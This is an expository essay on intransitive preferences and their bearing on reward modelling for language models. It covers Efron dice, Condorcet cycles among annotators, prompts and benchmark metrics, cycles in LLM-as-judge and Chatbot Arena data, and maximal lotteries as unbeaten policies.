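Four dice that the statistician Bradley Efron invented in the 1960s reach the maximum for their number. Their faces are as follows:

- A: 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4
- B: 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5
- C: 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6
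- D: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3

B beats A, C beats B, D beats C and A beats D, each with probability 2/3. If these were four policies, then whichever one a developer deployed, another would give the better answer two times out of three.

The limits apply whenever the lotteries are independent and a single ranking decides every comparison. They also hold under the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the same choice probabilities as adding independent random noise from a particular distribution to each reward and picking the larger total. They don't hold when annotators have different rankings, so a three-way cycle with every link above 61.8 percent would suggest that people disagree or that the judgements depend on something besides a fixed ranking.

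### When wins can be chained

Developers often compare a new model only with the previous one. If the new model wins, and the previous model beat the one before it, developers can't in general conclude that the new model beats the oldest of the three, but they can if the wins are strong enough.

The exact condition comes from work by Trybuła and, independently, Suck. De Schuymer (2005), in *Comparison of Random Variables from a Game-Theoretic Perspective*, calls it dice-transitivity. Take the three win probabilities round a loop (p over q, q over r, r over p), with ties counted as half, and label them α ≤ β ≤ γ. Then

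α + βγ ≤ 1,

and the same inequality must hold when we go round the loop in the opposite direction. In the opening example, the sum is 0.52 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.88, well inside the limit. De Schuymer proves the inequality by building the dice one face at a time, always adding a new highest number, and checking that each addition preserves it. The thesis also proves the converse for three lotteries: any three win probabilities that satisfy the condition in both directions can come from some set of three dice. For four dice, satisfying the condition on every loop of three is necessary but no longer sufficient.

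The threshold for chaining follows from this condition. Suppose that p beats q and q beats r, both with probability t, but r beats p with some probability x above one half. There are two cases:

- If x is the smallest of the three probabilities, then x + t² ≤ 1. Since x is more than one half, t² must be less than one half, and t must be below 0.707.
- If t is the smallest, then t + tx ≤ 1, and t must be below 2/3.

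If the product of the two win probabilities is at least one half, r cannot beat p. This is the case when both are at least 1/√2, or about 70.7 percent, and also when one is 60 percent and the other is 85 percent.

Above the threshold, p is guaranteed to beat r with probability at least t². Two win rates of 80 percent therefore guarantee at least 64 percent, but two of 71 percent guarantee only 50.4 percent. That is too low to extend the guarantee to another model, so a long series of models that each beat the previous one 71 percent of the time could still end with one that loses to the first.

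The threshold also cannot be any lower. Suppose policy p always answers c, q answers a with probability 0.3 and d otherwise, and r answers b with probability 0.7 and e otherwise. Then r beats p and p beats q, each 70 percent of the time, but q beats r 51 percent of the time.

Dice-transitivity can also rule out a single ranking as the cause of an observed cycle. For example, a single ranking cannot produce win probabilities of 70, 70 and 60 percent around a loop, because 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1.09, which exceeds 1. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand calculated how restrictive the condition is by choosing three win probabilities uniformly at random. All three exceed one half in 12.5 percent of triples, but only 1.1 percent of triples do so and could also come from independent lotteries. A single ranking can therefore explain about one in eleven of the triples that look like cycles.

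### Cycles in small samples

The probabilities above are what a developer would find after very many comparisons. With only one comparison for each pair of policies, cycles can appear by chance.

*On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) proves that if a person compares three lotteries in pairs, drawing a fresh outcome from both lotteries each time, the three results form a cycle with probability at most 8/27, or 29.6 percent, assuming that no two lotteries share an outcome. A version of the policies above reaches this limit. Let p always answer c, let q draw a with probability 1/3 and d otherwise, and let r draw b with probability 2/3 and e otherwise. The win probabilities are 2/3 for p over q, 5/9 for q over r and 2/3 for r over p. The results form a cycle if these favoured policies all win, which has probability 20/81, or all lose, which has probability 4/81.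 The total is 24/81 = 8/27.

The bound is only slightly higher than the rate of cycles for identical policies. If p, q and r have identical distributions over a great many responses, so that ties are rare, each comparison is a coin toss. Two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, which gives a probability of 1/4. A single observed cycle is therefore almost no evidence of a real one. Rubinstein and Segal note that the probability of finding a cycle among single comparisons approaches one as the number of identical policies grows.

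Reusing responses across comparisons reduces accidental cycles in the data, but it doesn't change the policies' true win probabilities. If an evaluator draws one response from each policy and asks Ruth to compare those three, Ruth cannot produce a cycle, because she is ranking three fixed responses. Rubinstein and Segal also considered an intermediate procedure, in which each new comparison reuses one outcome from the previous comparison, but the last comparison needs a fresh draw from the first lottery. The maximum probability of a cycle is then 1/4.

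### How common real cycles are

The examples so far were designed to cycle. To find out whether policies would often cycle without being designed to, mathematicians have studied dice with random faces. The answer depends heavily on how they choose the faces.

The best-known result comes from *The Probability That a Random Triple of Dice Is Transitive*, by the open online collaboration Polymath (2022). In the balanced sequences model it studies, an n-sided die is a sequence of n whole numbers from 1 to n, with repeats allowed, that add up to n(n + 1)/2, and every such sequence is equally likely. As n grows, the probability that three random dice form a cycle tends to 1/4. This is the same probability as if three coin tosses decided which die beat which, and the highest possible for three dice drawn independently from the same distribution.

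*Intransitive Dice* had conjectured this for a slightly different model, in which the order of the faces doesn't matter and every distinct collection of faces is equally likely. Sah and Sawhney later proved that the limit is 1/4 for this model too. The coin-toss comparison doesn't hold for four dice, however, because the chance that four random dice beat one another in a given circular order tends to a limit above the 1/16 that coin tosses would give.

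If larger numbers stand for better responses, the fixed total gives all the dice the same average rank, so the models represent policies that are exactly equal on one obvious measure of quality. Sah and Sawhney point out that without a fixed total, the die with the larger total nearly always wins and cycles become rare.

Cycles usually stay rare even when all the dice have the same average. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hazła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) considers dice whose faces are drawn from a continuous distribution and required to add up to zero. For any distribution other than the uniform one, under mild conditions, the probability of a cycle tends to zero as the number of faces grows. The winner is almost always the die whose faces have the higher average percentile in the distribution they came from. That average is a Borda score, the probability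 of beating a draw from a fixed comparison distribution, which here is the distribution of the faces. Dice with equal totals can still have different Borda scores, and these put the dice in order. The uniform distribution is an exception because equal totals force the Borda scores to be equal too.

These limits apply to random dice, not real policies, so they can't be used to estimate how often preferences between language models form cycles. They suggest looking for cycles among policies with nearly equal Borda scores, where the win probabilities are close to one half and hardest to measure.

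Whether policies cycle also depends on the shape of their distributions. De Schuymer shows that independent normally distributed quantities never cycle, even if their variances differ. The same is true whenever the distributions are symmetric about their averages, because the one with the higher average then wins at least half the time. The policies p, q and r from the start of the section form a cycle because q and r are lopsided in different ways. Policy q is usually poor but occasionally excellent, while r is usually good but sometimes poor.

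## Cycles from pooling annotators, prompts and criteria

Ruth's cycles required policies that answer partly by chance, but fixed responses can also form a cycle when we combine several people's preferences. A majority may prefer a to b, a majority b to c, and a majority c to a. Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and the loop is now called a Condorcet cycle.

The prompt about a loss will do as an example. Leave out the stock reply d, and suppose that three annotators rank the other responses as follows:

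- Ruth still ranks them a, b, c, from secular comfort to an appeal to faith.
- Omar is religious but likes a light touch, so he ranks them b, c, a.
- Lena would accept either kind of comfort but finds the mixture insincere. She ranks them c, a, b.

Ruth and Lena prefer a to b, Ruth and Omar prefer b to c, and Omar and Lena prefer c to a. Each preference in this cycle has a share of two thirds, which is more than the 61.8 percent limit for three independent lotteries and a single ranking. Pooling cannot raise all three shares above two thirds, because each annotator's ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so the shares add up to at most 200 percent. Shares of 70, 70 and 65 percent add up to 205 percent, so no population of consistent annotators could produce them.

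On a line from secular to religious, the responses fall in the order a, b, c. Ruth and Omar each have a favourite and like responses less the further they lie from it on either side, but Lena creates the cycle by ranking the middle response last. Black proved in 1948 that majorities never cycle when an odd number of voters all have "single-peaked" preferences like Ruth's and Omar's along the same line. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies this theorem to AI benchmarks. People with single-peaked preferences can therefore disagree sharply about religion without creating a cycle, as long as they agree on the order of the responses.

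The three rankings need not be equally common to produce the cycle. If everyone holds one of the three, the cycle exists exactly when each is held by less than half the population. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, found by simulation that about 6 percent of all possible mixtures of the six rankings produce a cycle.

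### The same cycle across prompts

Prompts can replace the three annotators. Suppose A, B and C are pure policies and Ruth alone judges their answers to three equally common prompts.

| Prompt | Ruth's ranking of the answers |
|---|---|
| A request for comfort | A, B, C |
| A maths question | B, C, A |
| A request for a poem | C, A, B |

Policy A beats B on the first and third prompts, B beats C on the first and second, and C beats A on the second and third. Averaged over the three prompts, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability two thirds. This cycle arises even though Ruth ranked the answers consistently on each prompt and each policy gave a fixed answer to each prompt.

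Whether the cycle appears depends on the mix of prompts. If more than half of them are maths questions, Ruth's ranking on maths decides every comparison and the order is B, C, A. Two developers with the same three models and the same annotator could therefore get different results, one a ranking and the other a cycle.

A developer who can train a new policy can avoid the cycle by making it answer like A on comfort, like B on maths and like C on poems. That policy never loses to any of the three. This doesn't work when Ruth, Omar and Lena disagree about a single prompt, because whichever response the developer picks, two of them prefer another one. Someone who has to choose among existing models can't avoid the cycle in either case.

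### When a reward can match the majority

At each of the three prompts above, some reward reproduces Ruth's ranking. No reward can reproduce a Condorcet cycle at a single prompt. Liu and colleagues say that a reward captures a population's preferences if r(y) > r(y′) whenever more than half of the people prefer y to y′. This condition is much weaker than the Bradley-Terry model, since the rewards only have to put the responses in the right order. For example, if 73 percent of people prefer a to b, 73 percent prefer b to c and 60 percent prefer a to c, no Bradley-Terry rewards fit these percentages, but any rewards with r(a) > r(b) > r(c) capture the preferences.

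The theorem assumes that no two responses are exactly tied. A reward that captures the majority preferences then exists if and only if the responses contain no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules out such a reward because each response in it would need a higher reward than the next, and so a higher reward than itself. If there is no cycle, some response must be unbeaten. Otherwise we could keep stepping from each response to one that beats it until we returned to a response we had already visited, which would complete a cycle. We can give the unbeaten response the highest reward, set it aside and repeat with the rest.

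To detect a Condorcet cycle, it is enough to check for cycles of three, because every longer cycle contains one. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle. If a beats c instead, then a, c and d form one. The same argument shortens any longer cycle, and repeating it leaves a cycle of three.

The theorem's guarantee covers single responses, not policies. With Ruth as the only annotator, there can be no Condorcet cycle at any prompt, and rewards that capture her preferences always exist. Her preferences still produced a Steinhaus-Trybuła cycle among three mixed policies in the previous section, and a cycle among three pure policies in the table above. A developer who finds no Condorcet cycles knows that majorities rank the responses to each prompt, but not whether they rank the policies.

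### Why random rankings nearly always cycle

Liu and colleagues also calculate how likely cycles are for a panel of at least three annotators who rank n responses. Each annotator draws a ranking independently from a Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. The annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Equal weights make all rankings equally likely, an assumption that voting theorists call impartial culture. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of at least one Condorcet cycle is at least

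1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the size of the panel and on the bounds, but not on n. As the number of responses grows, a cycle becomes almost certain.

If the responses are divided into groups of three, then under the Luce model an annotator's ranking of one group is independent of their ranking of another, so whether one group contains a cycle is independent of whether the others do. With three annotators and equal weights, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings of a group form a cycle, or 5.6 percent. For n responses, the probability that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3), which falls below 5 percent at 159 responses.

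Agreement among annotators makes cycles much less likely but doesn't rule them out. If three responses have weights of 9, 3 and 1, annotators prefer the first to the second 75 percent of the time and the first to the third 90 percent of the time. The pooled preferences of three annotators then form a cycle with probability 0.8 percent instead of 5.6 percent. If weights can differ by up to a factor of nine, the argument guarantees a 95 percent chance of a cycle once there are about 2,460 responses.

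A language model has far more than 2,460 possible responses to almost any prompt. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model is very unlikely to capture human preferences accurately, which is too strong, mainly because the theorem fixes the size of the panel while the number of responses grows. Under the Luce model, the share of the wider population that prefers y to y′ is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Unless some weights are equal, the population therefore has no Condorcet cycles. The panel's cycles come from sampling, and for any fixed set of responses with unequal weights they disappear as the panel grows. The theorem does show that the majorities of a small panel will contradict every reward on at least one pair of responses, which is a real limit on rewards if those few annotators are the only people whose preferences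 count.

The bounds on the weights also matter. On a factual question, nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, so the weights of correct and wrong answers differ enormously, and cycles that mix them are very rare. But thousands of correct answers differ only in wording and have nearly equal weights. Most of the predicted cycles should be among responses like these, where it hardly matters which one the model gives.

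One response can still beat all the others when some of those others form a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 percent preference. Whether such a response exists also determines whether the unbeaten policy has to mix responses (see the next section).

Real annotators belong to groups with different outlooks, so they do not draw their rankings independently from a single distribution. The Luce model leaves these groups out. If a population consists of equal numbers of people like Ruth, Omar and Lena, a two-thirds majority holds each preference in the cycle, and a larger panel will not remove the cycle. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked along one line, there is no cycle however many responses there are. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about the cycles that would matter most.

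### Close votes

When very many voters rank three options at random, majorities cycle 8.8 percent of the time. Hazła and colleagues proved that if every pairwise vote happens to be almost tied, all possible patterns of pairwise winners become equally likely in the limit of many voters. "Almost tied" means that the margins are small compared with the square root of the number of voters, which for 10,000 voters is well under 100 votes. With three options, the probability of a cycle then rises to one quarter. With ten options, the probability that one of them beats all the others falls from 51 percent to about 2 percent.

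This result also depends on random rankings. Suppose half of the annotators rank the responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair is then tied. If we add one more annotator, their single consistent ranking decides all three votes, so no cycle can appear. Cycles are easiest to produce when votes are close, but closeness alone doesn't produce them.

### Conflicting benchmark metrics

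A single evaluator who applies several criteria faces the same problem as a panel. Gordienko and colleagues treated a benchmark's metrics as voters and the models as candidates. They used results for 23 language models on MMLU, a test with questions in 57 subjects. The results came from HELM, an evaluation framework that records running time and output length as well as accuracy. Three of the models had the following results on formal logic.

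| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three metrics and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This count doesn't measure how often cycles occur. Across their 198,702 combinations of a subject, a set of models and a set of metrics, majority voting among the metrics gave a transitive result in 93.65 percent of cases, compared with 66.64 percent for random rankings of the same sizes.

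The average combines very different results for different kinds of metric. Four of the six metrics measure accuracy, marking the same answers in slightly different ways. Combining three accuracy metrics gave a transitive result 100.00 percent of the time, after rounding, compared with 80.84 percent for one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. These cycles come mostly from real trade-offs between criteria, although the choice of questions also has some effect. When Gordienko and colleagues resampled the questions and recalculated accuracy, time and length, rankings that had been transitive stayed entirely unchanged in 75.6 percent of samples on average.

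People may also weigh criteria differently from one comparison to the next, but some data that look like evidence of this are artificial. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes four "cyclic" datasets of 216 to 363 examples each, built from responses rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The researchers created the cycles by comparing each pair of responses on a different quality. The datasets are useful for testing models that can represent cycles, but they can't show how often cycles occur in people's actual preferences.

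### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human annotators with a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one. Cycles are much easier to measure with a model, because it can compare every pair of responses to every prompt as many times as needed.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two judges compare three models' answers to each prompt in a standard set of instructions. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. The researchers did this for four sets of three models, some far apart in quality and some close together. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tested another judge, Qwen2.5-Max, and reported a far higher figure.

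| Study | Judge | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% | Prompts with non-transitive preferences among three answers |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% | The same |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | 68% | Answers that belong to any cyclic group |

The last figure is not comparable with the others. Yu and colleagues record a tie whenever the judge changes its verdict after the two answers swap places, and they count a tie as a link in both directions. If a ties with b, b ties with c, and a beats c, all three answers count as non-transitive, although there is no cycle of strict wins. In a large set of answers, a few ties can link most of them into one non-transitive group. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of possible triples that form a directed cycle.

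The GPT-3.5-Turbo figure is close to the 25 percent that a judge would get by tossing a coin for every pair. Xu and colleagues found that the order of the answers affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96 percent of prompts, so much of what they measured was a preference for an answer's position. GPT-4-Turbo cycled less often, with its highest rate, 8.45 percent, when all three models were of similar quality. But it sometimes cycled even on prompts where swapping the answers changed none of its verdicts.

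These cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts. None of the 1,140 possible triples among 20 models formed a cycle. A few cycles appeared when the researchers made only one call per comparison, with the answers in random order. This is good evidence that pooling prompts need not produce cycles in practice, at least among models that differ as much as these.

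Other work also suggests that close comparisons are the main source of cycles. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that 85 to 90 percent of judges' transitivity violations involve ties. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) recommends treating cycles as errors and removing them from training data, but concedes that its method may discard valid preferences if the cycles are genuine.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare every pair within each of four sets: 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings of the question, with repeated samples. If a model had one ranking plus independent random noise, then whenever i usually beats j and j usually beats k, i should beat k at least as often as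 i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. The models broke this rule more than sampling noise could explain in nearly every case, and the result held when the researchers fixed the wording and the order.

Preferences can break the rule without forming a cycle. If A beats B 70 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent of the time, and A beats C 60 percent of the time, the rule is broken but the ranking is still clear. Chawla and colleagues also report actual cycles. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, the model gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

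Their explanation is that a model acts like a panel, using one consistent ranking on some occasions and a different one on others. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. The researchers suggest that the rankings reflect different values in the training data, but values cannot fully explain the result, because it took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers to factual questions about city populations.

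### Human preference data

There is little evidence on whether such cycles occur among people. Most preference datasets have one annotator and one choice per prompt, which cannot reveal a Condorcet cycle. Even the Community Alignment data, with ten or more judgements on some prompts, are too sparse. If 55 percent of people preferred each response in a three-way cycle to the next, about 400 people would have to judge all three pairs at the same prompt before each share differed from one half by two standard errors. If two thirds did, 32 people would still be needed.

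The best test so far of whether cycles are just noise uses votes on whole models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) starts with 57,477 of these comparisons and leaves out ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This leaves 32 models and 15,001 votes on 74 of the 496 possible pairs. The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores and measured how much of the variation in the win rates was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could account for it. They then simulated the votes 2,000 times, assuming the fitted scores were correct. Fewer than 1 percent of the simulations had as large a cyclic part as the real votes (p = 0.008).

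The result is good evidence that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit exactly, but it doesn't establish that a majority cycle exists, since the earlier shares of 73, 73 and 60 percent would also contribute to the cyclic part. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a larger analysis of 1.8 million Arena votes, suggests that this kind of misfit is common but usually has little effect on the ranking. Votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry scores predicted, perhaps because users notice the few details on which near-copies differ. A correction roughly halved the error in the odds between related models but hardly changed the leaderboard order.

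*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked at every case in the Arena data where one model beat a second and the second beat a third, and found that the Bradley-Terry ranking put the three in that order 77.29 percent of the time. The other 23 percent is not a rate of cycles, because it also includes cases where a pair had so few votes that the weaker model won by luck and the ranking corrected the result.

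Even a well-established cycle in the Arena would be hard to interpret, because each comparison involves a different user, a different prompt and a newly sampled response from each model. The cycle could come from disagreement among people, differences between prompts, or randomness in the models' responses.

Outside AI, large departures from transitivity seem to be uncommon. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), which examines elections, ratings of jokes and a fighting game, describes them as empirically rare in pairwise competitions. Chawla and colleagues found that human choices in the same moral dilemmas fitted a mixture equivalent to about 2.6 rankings, but whether a mixture produces a cycle depends on which rankings it contains.

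The most suitable human data come from a Google DeepMind experiment on group deliberation. In each of its 2,710 panels, five people ranked the same four statements written by a language model, so Condorcet cycles could be counted directly. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses these rankings to measure how often a fitted reward reverses a majority's preference. Where majority preferences form a cycle and so cannot all be satisfied, its method drops some of them. A count of the cycles would be accurate for these panels, but because each panel has only five people, it would not show whether the same statements would still form a cycle if thousands of people ranked them.

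## Choosing an unbeaten policy when no ranking exists

If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, the responses have no ranking, and whichever one a policy always gives, most people would prefer another. A policy that picks among the three at random avoids this problem. In the cycle that Ruth, Omar and Lena produced, two of the three annotators hold each preference. If one policy gives each response with probability one third and its rival always answers a, the two tie when the first policy draws a. The first policy wins a third of the time when it draws b and two thirds of the time when it draws c, so it wins half the time overall, counting a tie as half a win. The result is the same against a rival that always answers b or c, and therefore against any mixture of the three, so no policy choosing among these responses beats the equal mixture.

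Voting theorists call such a lottery a maximal lottery. In terms of the population margin M, a lottery p is maximal if

M(p, q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q.

Checking a policy against the rivals that always give one response is enough, because its margin against a mixture is an average of its margins against the mixture's parts. Kreweras proposed choosing an unbeaten lottery in 1965, and Fishburn developed the idea in 1984. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), Kreweras used only the direction of each majority, while Fishburn allowed any function of the margins that changes sign when the margin does. The definition above uses the margins themselves. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) brought the same lottery into machine learning under the name "von Neumann winner".

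### Why one always exists

The proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Imagine a game in which two players each choose a lottery, p and q, and the second player pays the first M(p, q). The best payoff that the first player can guarantee is

v = max_p min_q M(p, q).

According to the minimax theorem, moving first is no disadvantage when players can choose lotteries, so v also equals min_q max_p M(p, q). The rest is short, as Brandt (2022) shows in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*. Swapping the two lotteries flips the sign of the margin, and therefore

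v = min_q max_p M(p, q) = min_q max_p −M(q, p) = −max_q min_p M(q, p) = −v.

Since v = −v, v must be 0. Some lottery p therefore guarantees a margin of at least zero against every rival, so p is maximal.

The proof requires a finite set of responses and the freedom to randomise among them, but not transitive preferences. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies the proof to language models by capping response length, which makes the number of possible responses finite.

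To find a maximal lottery, we look for probabilities p(x) that satisfy

p(x) ≥ 0 for every response x,

Σ p(x) = 1,

Σ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every response y, where both sums run over x.

These conditions form a linear program, which computers can solve in time polynomial in the number of responses. A few hundred candidate responses are easy to handle. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so training methods have to approximate the solution.

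When three responses form a cycle, the unbeaten policy chooses each one with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In Brandt's example, a beats b by a margin of 1, b beats c by 1/3, and c beats a by 2/3. The probabilities of a, b and c are therefore in the ratio 1/3 to 2/3 to 1, which gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

The maximal lottery is nearly always unique. It is always unique when an odd number of annotators each rank the responses without ties. Exact ties can produce more than one maximal lottery. For example, if there are only two responses and annotators split evenly between them, every mixture of the two is maximal.

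### The four budgets

Brandl and Brandt work through a larger case in which 100 delegates, who fall into four groups, must choose among budgets A to D.

| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

The next table gives the number of delegates who prefer the row's budget to the column's, minus the number who prefer the column's.

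| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | −10 | 80 |
| B | −40 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| C | 10 | −10 | 0 | 80 |
| D | −80 | 10 | −80 | 0 |

Every budget loses to at least one other. A beats B by 40, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10, so the formula for three responses gives A, B and C weights in the ratio 10 to 10 to 40. The candidate is therefore 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C. Its margins against the four budgets are:

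- against A: 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × (−40) + 2/3 × 10 = 0
- against B: 1/6 × 40 + 1/6 × 0 + 2/3 × (−10) = 0
- against C: 1/6 × (−10) + 1/6 × 10 + 2/3 × 0 = 0
- against D: 1/6 × 80 + 1/6 × (−10) + 2/3 × 80 = 65

None is negative, so no budget and no mixture of budgets beats this one. Against D, it wins 82.5 percent of comparisons.

The weights can be surprising, since C's large share comes from A's big lead over B. If that lead grew from 40 to 80, C's share would rise to 80 percent, while A and B would fall to 10 percent each. The mixture must not lose to A, so the more heavily B loses to A, the more often the mixture must use C, which beats A.

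Brandl and Brandt treat the mixture as a division of money, with 25.0 percent going to education, 26.7 to transport, 30.0 to health and 18.3 to the military. They acknowledge that this ignores diminishing returns and interactions between departments. These limitations don't apply to a randomised policy, because its mixture is an actual lottery.

### When the unbeaten policy has to mix

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by majority. Liu and colleagues prove that if no two responses tie, an unbeaten pure policy exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and that this policy is then the only maximal lottery. This is because a policy that always gives the Condorcet winner beats any policy that sometimes gives something else. Conversely, if a pure policy is unbeaten and there are no ties, its response must beat all the others.

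Without ties, the unbeaten policy mixes responses exactly when no response beats all the others. A cycle among some responses doesn't always lead to mixing: in the earlier example, where three responses form a cycle and a fourth narrowly beats each of them, the unbeaten policy always gives the fourth. When the policy does mix, it uses at least three responses, because a mixture of only two would lose to whichever of the two beats the other.

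How often mixing is necessary depends on who votes. Liu and colleagues show that, for a fixed panel of annotators drawn from the Luce model with bounded weights, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists tends to zero as responses are added. With three annotators and n responses, it falls roughly as 1/√n. Like their theorem on cycles, this result is a sampling effect. In the wider population, the response with the highest weight still beats all the others.

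Real elections usually have a Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies that concluded Condorcet's paradox is probably not widespread. They also cite simulations with 15 voters whose preferences depend on distance in a space of political positions. A Condorcet winner existed 98 percent of the time with three alternatives but 59 percent of the time with 50, and language models offer far more alternatives than that.

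The mixing that Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences does so only when majorities conflict. If a and b are the only responses and 51 percent of people prefer a, the maximal lottery always chooses a. Random dictatorship, a rule that picks an annotator at random and gives that person's favourite response, would choose b 49 percent of the time.

### Arrow's conditions without transitivity

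Brandl and Brandt's case for adding up margins starts from Arrow's theorem of 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of at least three alternatives into a collective ranking. He showed that any such rule that meets two reasonable conditions makes one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. Brandl and Brandt keep both conditions, apply them to lotteries, and drop the requirement that preferences be transitive.

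They do require every preference relation, individual or collective, to have three properties:

- Continuity: a strict preference survives any small enough change in the probabilities.
- Convexity: if p and q are both better than s, so is every mixture of p and q, and likewise for "worse", "at least as good" and "at most as good".
- Symmetry: among the mixtures of any three lotteries, the lines that join equally good ones are either parallel or all meet at one point.

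Together these are equivalent to having an SSB utility function, so they allow both expected utility and PC preferences. The rule that combines individual preferences must meet three more conditions, the first two of which are Arrow's:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers p, the group does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's preferences among lotteries over some set of responses depend only on individuals' preferences among those same lotteries.
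- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which preference.

Finally, the rule must work for a "rich" range of individual preferences. The range must treat all responses alike and include complete indifference, as well as the exact reverse of every preference in it. For any preference in the range and any set of up to four responses, the range must also include a preference that agrees with the first on that set but ranks some response outside the set below every response in it.

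The first theorem shows that, with at least four alternatives, a rule can meet all these conditions only if every individual has PC preferences. The second shows that, with at least five alternatives and PC preferences, any rule that satisfies Pareto optimality and independence adds up individual margins with positive weights. Anonymity makes the weights equal, so the population margin is the only possible rule.

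Neither theorem holds with fewer alternatives. With three, a rule could give slightly more weight to a preference for first place over third than to one for first over second. With four, a rule could add up margins for every combination of preferences except a specially chosen one.

Independence prevents a rule from using strength of preference. Suppose one annotator's utilities for a, b and c are 1, 0 and 0, and another's are 1/3, 1 and 0. The totals are 4/3 for a and 1 for b, so a rule that adds utilities ranks a above b. If the first annotator's utility for b were 1/2, the total for b would be 3/2 and the rule would rank b above a. But the first annotator would still prefer a to b, and would compare lotteries over just those two responses exactly as before. The change shows up only in comparisons that involve c, which independence doesn't allow the rule to use when ranking a and b. PC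 preferences avoid this problem because they count every strict preference between two responses as 1.

People who think strong preferences should count for more can therefore reject independence instead of accepting the conclusion. The theorems show that only PC preferences can be combined under these conditions, not that annotators have such preferences.

Even pairwise comparison satisfies independence only for sets that contain all the lotteries over certain responses. It would fail if independence had to hold for any two policies, because the result also depends on the size of each person's margin, as it did with policy m. Brandl and Brandt note that no rule would meet all the conditions if independence had to hold for every convex set of lotteries.

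We have to drop the transitivity requirement for individuals as well as for the group, because PC preferences can cycle, as Ruth's did. If we required individual preferences over lotteries to be transitive, the impossibility result would apply again.

### How choices stay consistent

Transitivity normally ensures that a best option exists and that choices from different menus are consistent. When the menu is convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its options, continuous and convex preferences ensure both, even without transitivity. Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that under these two conditions on preferences, every closed, convex set of lotteries contains an unbeaten one.

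Contraction, one of two requirements for choices to be consistent with each other, requires that an option chosen from a large menu is still chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Choosing an unbeaten lottery meets this requirement because removing rivals cannot make that lottery lose. In the budget example, withdrawing D leaves the mixture of A, B and C as the choice. Recalculating Borda scores after a withdrawal can violate contraction, because a may win against b and c together but lose to b once c is gone.

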